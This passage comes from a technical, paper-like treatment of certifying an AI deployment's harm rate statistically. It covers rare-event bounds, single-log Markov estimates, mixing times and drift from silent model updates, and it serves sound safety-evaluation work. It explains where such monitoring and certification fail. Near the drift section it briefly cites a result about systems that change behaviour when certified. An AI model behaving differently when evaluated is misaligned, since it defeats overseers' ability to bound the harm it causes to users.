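Only more data or a lower cap can reduce the addition much. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 431,000 draws from each state. The table shows how many independent trials without an occurrence are needed to exclude a given rate. The last column shows how much harm an outcome at exactly that rate could still add, with M = 1,000 and γ = 0.9.

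| Rate to exclude | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30.0 million | 46.1 million | 0.0009 |

Safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, can only bound the harm rate at 0.57%. Kaur also finds that a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at half that rate, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. But 520 prompts are plenty for harms that occur in 1% of responses.

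Large deployers have enough messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so 30 million arrive in less than half an hour. But a message counts as a trial only if someone would have noticed the severe outcome. If the judge misses 30% of severe outcomes, the limit rises from 3/N to about 4.3/N. The trials must also start from the state in question, and a rare state may have only a few.

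### Outcomes that take several steps

An agent may have to pass several milestones to cause severe harm, such as getting a password, gaining access to a server and then copying its data. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each milestone separately, from a prepared state, can take far fewer trials than testing the whole chain.

In one example, a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If the four success probabilities were equal and above 0.088, the chance of 40 failures would be less than 2.5%. Unequal probabilities that made 40 failures equally likely would have a smaller product, so at 97.5% confidence the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.00006. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a run of four successes can end at any of B−3 points in B attempts.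 The chance of completing the task is then at most (B−3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.00006 by testing the whole chain would take about 61,000 trials. If the agent instead keeps each milestone it has passed, the bound from the same 40 failures stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

This saving depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that after every possible history in deployment, the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than from the prepared state. Their audit doesn't test this, and a limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition is present in a share r of runs, and every attempt succeeds in those runs and fails in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of r. Multiplying these gives r² for the whole chain, but the true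 rate is r. The hidden fault discussed earlier causes the same problem.

### The median-of-means estimate

For processes whose span is much larger than the standard deviation of V, Pananjady and Wainwright propose a different estimator. For each state, they split the N draws into K equal blocks, average V over the next states in each block and take the median of the K averages. With M̂V for these medians, the estimate is the solution of

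V̂ = r̂ + γM̂V̂.

The median isn't a linear function of the data, so the deployer can't solve for the values by elimination. Repeated passes still converge, as they do for the plug-in estimate, because changing the values by at most x changes each block's average, and therefore the median, by at most x.

Their Theorem 3 sets K = 8·log(4D/δ). With probability at least 1−δ,

‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ c/(1−γ) · √(log(8D/δ)/N) · [ γ‖σ(V)‖∞ + ρ ],

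where c is again a universal constant. The span has disappeared, because one freak draw can spoil only one block. For the median to be far off, about half of the blocks must be far off together, and the probability of that falls exponentially with K.

A simulation compared the two estimators on the many-copy process from Proposition 1, with 10,000 draws per state. Median-of-means had the smaller error in every setting. The largest setting at γ = 0.99 has 300 states, and in a typical sample about three of the 100 start states show a jump. The plug-in estimate is too high for those three by about γζ/N. The median-of-means error is about 30 times smaller because that estimator ignores the jumps, which amounts to setting their probability to zero.

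That makes the method a poor choice for certifying rare harm. Its error bound also contains the true standard deviation σ(V), which the deployer doesn't know. In the example with the severe outcome, σ(V) is about 3.2 for ordinary work, but a sample that missed that outcome would give an estimate of 0.0089. The deployer could instead use the declared cap M to bound σ(V), since a harm of at most M with probability at most 3/N has a standard deviation of at most about M·√(3/N). The theorem divides this by another √N, which gives a term of order M/N, the same order as the span term the method was meant to avoid.

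The median can also discard severe harms that the deployer did observe. With five states and δ = 0.05, the method splits 10,000 draws into 48 blocks. If the severe outcome had a probability of 0.001, the draws from ordinary work would contain about ten cases, in at most ten or so blocks. Most blocks would have none, so the median would put the value of ordinary work below 0.01, when the true value is 8.8.

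### Expected harm and the chance of a catastrophe

The deployer could not work out how likely a catastrophe is even from a policy's exact value. For example, one policy might do 0.01 units of harm at every step, while another does 1,000 units with probability 0.00001 at each step and otherwise none. At γ = 0.9, both have a value of 0.1. Over 1,000 runs averaging ten steps each, the first policy does about 100 units of harm, while the second has about a 90% chance of doing none and otherwise does at least 1,000 units. A deployer that can compensate people for small harms might not mind which policy it runs, but the difference matters a great deal if the large harm is irreversible.

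The deployer can therefore certify the chance of a catastrophe separately. It gives the severe outcome a harm score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, and ends the run when the outcome occurs. The value of a state is then the probability that the severe outcome happens before the run stops. Liu and colleagues define the same quantity for text generation, as the chance that a partly written response will end up meeting the definition of a rare event. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write out its recursion, the Bellman equation with γ = 1. They also explain that it can't be solved exactly for a language model because there are too many possible texts. Even for the small model GPT-2, ten tokens allow about 10^47.

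A probability can't exceed 1, so this certificate doesn't need a cap on harm. In the example, the limit of 0.00048 per step gives a chance of at most 0.43% per run. The deployer can report this next to the certified level of 0.038 for all other harm. These two numbers are more informative than the combined figure of 4.35, which depends almost entirely on the chosen cap.

### Estimating rates that direct sampling can't reach

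Recent methods estimate much rarer behaviour from small samples, but each relies on something the sample can't confirm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal activations so that the model produces harmful responses more often, then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a response of probability 0.00001 appears in 1% of the altered model's output. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 cases with a weight of about 0.001 each, giving an estimate of about 0.00001 with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

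Yang and colleagues instead adjusted the model's weights and tested events as rare as 1 in a billion. On GPT-2, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

Importance sampling works only if the altered model covers every important way the event can happen. If there are two equally likely ways and it covers only one, the estimate is half the true probability, and the computed standard error does not reflect the omission. As a safeguard, the deployer could draw half of the N samples from the original model. But if those samples contain no case of the missing kind, they only show that its probability is below about 6/N, which is no improvement on ordinary sampling.

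Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method pauses generation at intervals, copies partial responses that seem likely to lead to the event and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but an unbiased estimate can still be too low in most samples, as the plug-in estimate was. Their normal approximation for its error holds only in the limit of many samples. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that methods that search for triggering inputs often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. They suggest that a cautious auditor may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

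The estimates of Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all apply to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Like the regenerated responses described earlier, their estimates leave out the user's reply. They propose simulating the user, which would make the estimates depend on the simulator as well.

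In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from one set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst query in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes they tested for such instructions, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time.

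The forecast assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a separate, far more dangerous group. A sample of 900 would contain no such queries 91% of the time, and the fitted line would then not reflect their risk. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate a policy, but a low one can support a certificate only if the deployer lists both assumptions in the certificate.

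## One continuous log instead of independent samples

The certificate in the running example uses 10,000 independent draws from each state, which a live system doesn't supply. Suppose the deployer has a single log of T transitions, and that the process is still Markov in its recorded states and doesn't change while the log grows. Two problems remain. The log visits some states far more often than others, and the number of visits to a state depends on what happened earlier in the log.

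The running example has this imbalance. In a log of 30,000 transitions, about 29,673 start in ordinary work, 297 in a risky step and 30 in harm.

The dependence arises because the visit counts contain information about the transitions. Call a transition out of a state an exit. In the example, the only way into harm is an exit from a risky step. If the log contains 297 visits to risky steps and 30 to harm, then 30 of the 297 exits must have led to harm, give or take one at the ends of the log. Given the counts, that share is no longer random, so we can't treat the exits as 297 independent draws and apply a standard inequality with N = 297.

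Random counts can also bias an estimate. Suppose the deployer stops the log at the first harm. Exactly one visit to a risky step has then led to harm, so the estimated probability of harm per visit is one divided by the number of visits. If the true probability is 0.1, these estimates average 0.256 over many such logs.

### Why exits from a state still behave like independent draws

We can model the process with a pile of cards for each state, prepared before the run begins. Each card names a next state, drawn independently from the transition probabilities of the pile's state. At each step, the process takes the top card from its current state's pile and moves to the state named on it. A log produced this way has the same distribution as a log of the original process. The tenth exit from a risky state uses the tenth card in that state's pile, however long the process takes to reach it.

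For any fixed n, the first n cards in a pile are independent draws. Only the number of cards used is random, and the deployer can cover that by making the inequality hold for every number that could occur. Maurer and Pontil's inequality, on which the explicit bound rests, then has to hold for D states, at most T counts and two directions of error. Giving each of these 2DT cases a failure probability of δ/(2DT) changes ℓ from log(4D/δ) to

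ℓ = log(4DT/δ).

Write n(s) for the number of exits from state s. With probability at least 1−δ, every state with at least two exits satisfies

|(P̂ − P)V|(s) ≤ a(s)·σ̂(V)(s) + b(s)·span(V),

where a(s) = √(2ℓ/(n(s)−1)) and b(s) = 7ℓ/(3(n(s)−1)). The rest of the derivation was algebra that never used independence between states, so it carries over:

|V̂ − V| ≤ γĜ[ a·σ̂(V) + b·span(V) ],

with a separate a and b for each state. For a log of 30,000 transitions at δ = 0.05, ℓ rises from 5.5 to 15.8. At the same number of exits, the standard-deviation term becomes 1.7 times as large and the span term 2.9 times.

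This bound has no term for how strongly successive steps depend on one another. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues make the same observation in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2017). Because of the Markov property, the accuracy of a state's estimated transition probabilities depends on how often the log visited that state, however slowly the influence of the starting state fades.

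The bound above requires the deployer to fix T in advance. To check the certificate after every step instead, the deployer can divide δ unequally, as with the scheduled looks earlier, and give count n the share 1/(n(n+1)). These shares add up to 1 over all n. This gives a confidence sequence, with

ℓ(s) = log(4D·n(s)(n(s)+1)/δ).

In the 30,000-step log, ℓ is then 12.3 for harm, 16.9 for a risky step and 26.1 for ordinary work. Being able to stop at any time therefore increases ℓ most for ordinary work, the most common state.

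A martingale inequality gives a tighter bound than a separate allowance for every count. A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero given everything so far, such as the number of moves from state i to state j minus the number expected from the visits to i. Neighbouring counts share nearly all their data, so they don't each need a separate allowance. Hsu and colleagues instead cover a grid of sizes, each 10% larger than the last, and the extra allowance grows like log log T instead of log T. For the nine transition probabilities of a three-state process and 30,000 steps, their method gives 11.4 for the number that plays the role of ℓ, compared with 16.2 for a separate allowance at every count.

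Another common idea is to thin the log by keeping only every k-th transition, with k large enough that the kept transitions are nearly independent. *Multiscale replay* (Nakul, Li and Pananjady, 2026) explains that the right k for algorithms that skip data this way depends on the mixing properties of the process, which users rarely know precisely in advance. If k is too large, the algorithm runs out of data early, and if it is too small, the remaining dependence usually keeps the error high. Thinning would also discard data where they are scarcest. With k = 10, the example's log would keep about three of its 30 visits to harm.

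### The running example as a single log

The easiest way to reuse the explicit bound is to replace N with the smallest visit count of any state, which is 30 in the 30,000-step log. At this ℓ, the formula's denominator is positive only if every state has at least about 3,770 visits, so the formula gives no bound. The required count rises with ℓ, which grows with T, so the deployer would need about five million transitions to get a bound.

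Keeping a separate count for each state does much better. A run that starts in ordinary work makes only 0.008 discounted visits to harm on average, so a poor estimate of what follows harm has little effect on the value of ordinary work. The repeated passes can again start from an error bound of 10. If a state has so few visits that the inequality allows a row error larger than span(V), the deployer can use span(V), the largest possible row error, instead.

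The table gives the certified levels at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, rounded up, for logs whose observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

| Data | Visits to harm | Ordinary work | Risky step | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of 30,000 | 30 | 0.49 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Log of 300,000 | 297 | 0.0168 | 0.169 | 1.17 |
| Log of 3 million | 2,967 | 0.0097 | 0.112 | 1.024 |
| Log of 10.1 million | 10,000 | 0.0089 | 0.105 | 1.013 |
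| Simulator, 10,000 draws per state | 10,000 | 0.0245 | 0.123 | 1.024 |
| Estimated value | | 0.0080 | 0.0971 | 1.0072 |

The shortest log gives no useful level for harm, since the largest possible value is 10. Its level for ordinary work is valid but 60 times the estimate. With 300,000 transitions, the level for ordinary work is lower than the simulator's, because the log contains almost 300,000 exits from that state. Matching the simulator for runs that start from harm takes about three million transitions, 100 times the simulator's total of 30,000 draws.

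The deployer can also recover the simulator's certificate exactly by running the log until every state has 10,000 exits and keeping only the first 10,000 from each. These are the first 10,000 cards in each pile, so they are a generative sample and the original ℓ of 5.5 applies. Harm occurs once in 1,011 steps on average, so this takes about 10.1 million steps, of which the deployer discards 99.7%. Using the whole log is better despite its larger ℓ, because it reduces the error bound for ordinary work from 0.0164 to 0.0008.

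A simulator can draw 10,000 next states from the harm state without hurting anyone, but 10,000 visits to that state in a live log are 10,000 actual harms. If the outcome is severe, no responsible deployer would wait for more visits. A state with no visits at all needs the limits declared in advance, as described in the discussion of rare harm.

### Mixing times and hitting times

Three quantities describe how long it takes to collect enough visits. The smallest stationary probability, μ_min, is the long-run share of steps spent in the least visited state (1/1011 in the running example). The mixing time, t_mix, is the number of steps needed for the state's distribution to come within total variation distance 1/4 of the long-run distribution from any starting state. A hitting time is the expected number of steps to reach one state from another.

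A chain can mix fast and still reach some states rarely. The running example mixes in a single step because almost every route leads straight back to ordinary work, but getting from ordinary work to harm takes about 1,010 steps on average.

Slow mixing makes visits to a state come in clumps. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Peng, 2026) analyses a two-state process that serves as an example. In one version, the process spends 1% of its time in a rare state, which it enters on average once per 10,000 steps spent in the common state and leaves after about 100 steps. A log of 10,000 steps that starts in the common state has 99 steps in the rare state on average, but 37% of such logs have none. If the state at each step were drawn independently with the same long-run shares, a log with no steps in the rare state would be practically impossible.

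Mixing matters for a certificate because it affects how long the deployer has to wait for the visits. Once the visits have occurred, the deployer can count them without ever knowing the mixing time.

A process can also reach every state quickly but mix slowly or never. In Peng's example, a process switches between two states at nearly every step. If it stays put with probability 0.001, it reaches the other state in 1.001 steps on average but takes 347 steps to mix, because for a long time anyone who knows the starting state can guess the current one from whether the number of steps is odd or even. If it always switches, the mixing time is infinite. Logs of AI systems can easily alternate like this, for example if the recorded state includes whether it is the user's turn or the model's. A guarantee based on the mixing time would then be useless, but one based on visit counts or hitting times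 would still work.

### Known rates for a single log

Most rates for a single log concern temporal difference (TD) learning, here in a version that updates only the current state's estimate after each transition. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) and *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) mainly study Q-learning, a method for finding the best policy. Q-learning reduces to TD learning when only one action is available.

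In the next table, H is the effective horizon, D is the number of states, and t_hit is the largest expected hitting time when the process runs backwards. The sizes omit constants and logarithms, and apply to target errors ε of at most 1 and scores between 0 and 1. The last column uses the running example's numbers with ε = 0.1.

| Method | Source | Total transitions | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
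| TD learning, independent draws | Li and colleagues, 2021 | D·H³/ε² | 300,000 |
| TD learning, single log | Li and colleagues, 2020 | H⁵/(μ_min·ε²) + H·t_mix/μ_min | 10 billion |
| TD learning, single log | Li and colleagues, 2021 | H⁴/(μ_min·ε²) + H·t_mix/μ_min | 1 billion |
| Variance-reduced TD learning, single log | Li and colleagues, 2020 | H³/(μ_min·ε²) + H·t_mix/μ_min | 100 million |
| TD learning, single log | Peng | H³/(μ_min·ε²) + t_hit | 100 million |

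In earlier bounds, the mixing time multiplied the whole sample size. Li and colleagues (2020) improved on these bounds by moving the mixing time into a separate term that doesn't depend on ε. They describe this term as the samples needed once to reach a steady state, after which the method behaves as if its data were independent draws from the long-run distribution.

Peng's bound, from September 2026, removes the remaining gap for ordinary TD learning. Its main term has the same H³ as the rate for independent draws, but with 1/μ_min in place of D. The two main terms would agree if the process visited all states equally often, because 1/μ_min would then equal D. In the running example 1/μ_min is 1,011 and D is 3, so uneven visits make the main term 337 times larger. The additional term of 1,010 steps is negligible.

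The hitting time runs backwards because TD learning spreads errors through later updates. An error in one state's estimate passes to other states, so its effect on the final estimate depends on transitions that haven't happened yet, which makes the standard martingale tools hard to apply. Peng reads the log from the end to the beginning, so that the weight on each error depends only on transitions already read. Peng also shows that the starting estimate's remaining influence disappears after a number of steps that includes the hitting time once, whereas earlier analyses multiplied the corresponding term by H.

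### What no method can do with a single log

Peng also proves a matching lower bound that applies to every procedure based on the log, including the plug-in estimate. It holds when H is at least 64 and the class of processes allows sufficiently long hitting times. The construction has one common state and two rare states that each have stationary probability p. One of the rare states has a harm score of 1, and the other two states score 0.

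The main term comes from two processes that are hard to tell apart, as in the earlier lower bound for independent draws. Their probabilities of switching between the two rare states differ by 16ε/H², which makes their values differ by more than 2ε. Each exit from a rare state adds evidence, measured by relative entropy, of at most order H·(ε/H²)², or ε²/H³. A log of T steps contains at most about 2pT such exits on average, so the total evidence is at most of order pTε²/H³. Telling the two processes apart therefore requires T to be at least of order H³/(pε²).

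The hitting-time term has a simpler cause. If the log never leaves the common state, it contains no information about the rare states, and two processes with very different values there would have produced the same log. The log therefore has to run long enough to reach the rare states, even if the harm scores and all the long-run probabilities are already known.

### Which of these results a deployer can compute

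None of the rates in the table gives an error bound that the deployer can compute directly from a log. They contain μ_min and either the mixing time or the hitting time, which are properties of the unknown process, and most have unspecified constants. Peng and Li and colleagues give versions of TD learning that set their step sizes from the observed visit counts. These versions don't need μ_min as an input, but their error guarantee still contains it.

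Peng's theorem for a constant step size, unusually, gives every constant, so we can evaluate it for the running example, where we know the true process. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, it requires a step size of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ transitions. The explicit bound with separate visit counts reaches the same accuracy with fewer than 500,000 transitions. Part of this gap comes from loose constants, and part from the worst-case factor H³. The theorem is useful for showing how the data requirement grows, but it would be a poor guide to how long a log to collect.

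The same caution applies to inequalities for averages of Markov data. In *Uncertainty quantification for Markov chain induced martingales*, Wu, Wei and Rinaldo (2026, revised May 2026) prove a Bernstein inequality for averages of vectors that depend on successive pairs of states and have an expected value of zero given the first state. Its leading term has the same form as for independent data, √(variance/n), and the dependence enters only through a second term that shrinks like n^(−3/4). But the inequality has an unspecified constant, and the second term contains the spectral gap, which measures how fast the process mixes and which the deployer would have to estimate.

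It also bounds the Euclidean length of the error vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length is never smaller than the sup-norm error, so a bound on it also bounds the error in every state, but that bound can be loose. If each of 1,000 states had an error of 0.01, the Euclidean error would be about 0.32.

Wu and colleagues also bound how far the distribution of such an average is from normal. For a fixed process, the normal approximation's error in the probability of any convex region is at most a constant times log n/n^(1/4), and their bound for TD learning has the same rate. At n = 30,000 that ratio is 0.78. Even if the constant were 1, reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 10¹⁴ steps. Normal-theory intervals may well be far more accurate than this in practice, but the theorem can't support a certificate with a 5% failure probability.

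### When the mixing time does matter

A deployer may want one overall number, such as the share of all steps that do harm. Mou, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation*, distinguish estimating an overall quantity from estimating something for every state. The data needed for an overall quantity need not grow with the number of states. However, the usual estimate averages over the whole log, and clumped visits make that average less reliable.

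The two-state process spends 1% of its time in a rare state, 100 steps at a stretch. If each of those steps does harm, an estimate of the harm rate from 10,000 independent draws from the long-run distribution would have a standard error of 0.001. With a log of 10,000 consecutive steps, the standard error is about 0.014, which is larger than the harm rate of 0.01. A deployer who used the formula for independent data would report a standard error about 14 times too small.

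To correct for this, the deployer needs an upper bound on the mixing time computed from the log itself. Hsu and colleagues gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run without prior knowledge of the process. They use visit counts to bound the error of each estimated transition probability, build a matrix from the estimates, and calculate how far the errors could move its eigenvalues. The spectral gap is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Together with the smallest stationary probability, it gives upper and lower bounds on the mixing time.

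Their method requires a reversible process, in which moves from i to j are as common in the long run as moves from j to i. The running example isn't reversible, because it moves from harm to ordinary work but never directly back. Many agent logs will fail this condition too, since tasks tend to proceed in one direction.

*Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (Wolfer, 2019) removes the requirement. Its method measures how fast the difference between two states' distributions of later states shrinks as the process takes more steps, using the two states for which this difference is largest. The result determines the mixing time to within a factor of about five. Part of the interval's width is proportional to √(D/n_min), where n_min is the smallest visit count. In the example's 30,000-step log, this is √(3/30), or 0.32, before multiplying by a logarithmic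 factor that the published theorem gives only up to a constant. The estimated quantity lies between 0 and 1, so a factor of three would make the interval useless.

The two approaches need very different amounts of data. Estimating the spectral gap of a reversible process to within a constant factor takes 1/(μ_min × gap) steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The clumped two-state process is reversible, and the formula gives 10,000 steps for it. Wolfer's method estimates the mixing time to within a factor of three using about D·t_mix²/μ_min steps, which is 3.8 million for the same process.

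Neither method can make up for states the log never visits. Hsu and colleagues construct two processes that behave identically until they reach a rare state, where their behavior differs enough to make them mix at different speeds. A log shorter than 1/(4·μ_min) steps will probably not reach that state, and no estimator can then tell whether the process mixes quickly.

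## When the live system changes or its sessions affect one another

The single-log bound assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next never change. An update to the model changes these probabilities partway through the log, and users who share an agent's memory can change them for one another. The error bound still shrinks as such a log grows, but it may shrink around the wrong value.

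### One name, several policies

A change to the system prompt, a tool or a safety filter creates a new policy, even if the model stays the same. A deployer who rents the model from a provider may not notice the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one the provider evaluated. One name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers publish a list matching each general name to the dated version it currently stands for. Even a dated version name doesn't rule out changes, because the provider assigns it and outsiders can't check the system prompt or filters behind it.

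*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift, in which the provider still considers the model the same, from the substitution of a different model. Tests that identify which of several known models is answering were designed to detect substitution and may miss drift.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 with 14 conversation openings about delusions, conspiracies and pseudoscience. They compared their results with those from August, when SpiralBench, a benchmarking project, had used the same openings on a model with the same name. In August, negative behaviours such as feeding a delusion outweighed positive ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. The sample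 of openings is small, and "latest" in the name indicates that the model may change. Still, a log running from August to October would have averaged two nearly opposite policies.

Smaller changes may be common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. Over more than four months they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, a 90-day log would have a 19% chance of spanning at least one. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so some of the changes may hardly have affected behaviour.

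Deployers also change their own systems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. The model stayed the same, so splitting a log by model name would not have revealed any of the three changes. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation.

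Users change too, and no version number records it. A transition includes the user's reply, so if users come to trust an agent and stop reading its requests for confirmation, a risky step becomes more likely to end in harm.

### Splitting the log

Suppose the running example has a log of three million transitions, and an update doubled the chance of a risky step for the last tenth of them. The update raised the value of ordinary work from 0.0080 to 0.0159. The pooled log gives an estimate of 0.0088 and a certified level of about 0.011, which is below the live policy's true value. More data from before the update would narrow the bound but move the estimate further from that value.

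One remedy is to split the log at the update and use only the later part, but this leaves less data and so loosens the error bound. With the original probabilities, the bound for ordinary work was about 0.009 for 300,000 transitions and less than 0.002 for three million. A deployer who updates every week may never collect enough data on one version to certify a rare state.

Splitting requires a record of what was running. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes when they do. A deployer can hash its own prompts, tool definitions and settings and store the result with every step. For a rented model, it can record the dated version if the provider offers one.

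The deployer can also hold updates back. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes compatibility gates, which block an update until it meets specified safety and performance standards. Blocking updates gives the log longer stretches under one policy, but it works only for updates the deployer can refuse.

Replaying old requests is an easy way to compare two versions. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. The probabilities of an outcome under the two versions can't differ by more than this share, so the share could serve as the t in the simulation lemma if the outcomes matched the next states.

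But when a model samples its replies, two runs of the same version can also differ. If a version produces a harmful reply to each request with probability 0.01, two runs will differ in whether the reply is harmful on about 2% of requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which runs of the same version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Entering 2.8% as t would add 0.25 to every value in the running example, where ordinary work has a value of 0.008. Replay is therefore better for finding requests to inspect than for estimating t.

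### Finding changes that nobody recorded

If the deployer knows the date of an update, it can compare the exits from each state before and after. Chauvin and colleagues make a similar comparison with a permutation test. They compute the difference between two samples, then repeatedly shuffle the measurements into two random groups and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If that is rare, the samples probably came from different systems. The deployer should shuffle whole sessions, because the steps within a session depend on one another.

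In the example, if an update doubles the probability of a risky step from 0.01 to 0.02, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level requires about 2,300 exits from ordinary work before the update and another 2,300 after it. Changes that involve rarer events are much harder to detect. If the update instead opened a direct route from ordinary work to harm with probability 0.0002, 2,300 exits would have a 63% chance of containing no instance of it.

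To detect changes at an unknown date, Chauvin and colleagues flag a difference between neighbouring 24-hour windows if it is far above the endpoint's usual variation. They mention the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart as an alternative. To detect a doubling of the risk from 0.01 to 0.02 in the example, the deployer adds a score to a running total after each exit from ordinary work. The score is the logarithm of the exit's probability at the higher risk divided by its probability at the lower risk, which gives 0.693 for a move to a risky step and −0.010 for any other move. The total resets to zero whenever it turns negative, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

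With a threshold of 11.5, false alarms come at least 100,000 exits apart on average, and the chart takes about 3,000 exits to detect the doubling. An increase to 0.012 would raise the value of ordinary work by a fifth, but the chart would hardly ever detect it, because the total would still tend to fall.

A test that finds no change doesn't show that the process is stable. If the observed rate is 0.01 in 2,300 exits on each side of a date, the 95% interval for the difference is still about ±0.006, more than half the rate itself. The certificate has to use the upper end of such an interval and allocate part of δ to it.

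Searching the log for a change point and then certifying only the data after it makes the choice of sample depend on the data. To keep the stated δ, the inequality for each state then has to hold for every possible starting step as well as for every number of exits. This adds log T to ℓ, which rises from 15.8 to 26.1 for a log of 30,000 transitions.

### An allowance for drift

If the system changes gradually, there is no clear point at which to split the log, but the deployer can assume a limit on the change. Suppose every transition row in effect while the log was recorded was within t of the current row in total variation. The pooled data then estimate a mixture of those rows, which is also within t of the current row. By the simulation lemma, the bound then needs an extra allowance of γ·t·span(V̂)/(1−γ). The deployer must also replace Maurer and Pontil's inequality with a martingale version,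 because the draws no longer share one distribution.

At t = 0.01 the allowance is about 0.09, but doubling the chance of a risky step adds only 0.008 to the value of ordinary work. If the deployer could rule out every change except moves between ordinary work and the risky step, they could replace the span with the difference between those two values, 0.089, and the allowance would fall to 0.008. The deployer must state this assumption in the certificate. It is a strong one, because a software update may well open a direct route to harm.

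When the system drifts, using a longer log can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the log gains 100,000 exits from ordinary work a day, and the chance of a risky step can change by at most 0.0001 a day. If the deployer uses the last n days, the sampling error at 95% confidence is about 0.0006/√n, and the error from drift is up to 0.00005·n. Their sum is smallest, at about 0.0005, with three or four days of data. With 30 days, it is about 0.0016.

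Drift continues after the log ends, so the certificate needs an expiry date. A certificate valid for 30 days must allow for the chance of a risky step, which could rise by another 0.003 over that period and add 0.0024 to the value of ordinary work. The log can help estimate past drift, but the limit on future drift is an assumption.

If a system changes its behaviour when it is certified, evidence gathered before then cannot bound the harm it causes afterwards, as Singh shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026).

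### Sessions from the same users

Even if nothing changes, 10,000 sessions may hold much less information than 10,000 independent ones. A person tends to make similar requests across sessions, so if one of their sessions is harmful, their others are more likely to be harmful too.

Faults in the serving system can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to return to the same wrong server. As a result, some users had many bad responses while most had none.

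Let each user contribute m sessions, let c be the correlation between two sessions of the same user, and let σ² be the variance of the harm in one session. The variance of the sum of n sessions contains σ² for each session plus c·σ² for each of its m−1 companions. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) · (1 + (m−1)c).

The average is therefore only as precise as an average over n/(1 + (m−1)c) independent sessions, a number called the effective sample size. For 10,000 sessions from 500 users, m is 20. With c = 0.1, the denominator is 2.9 and the effective sample size is about 3,450.

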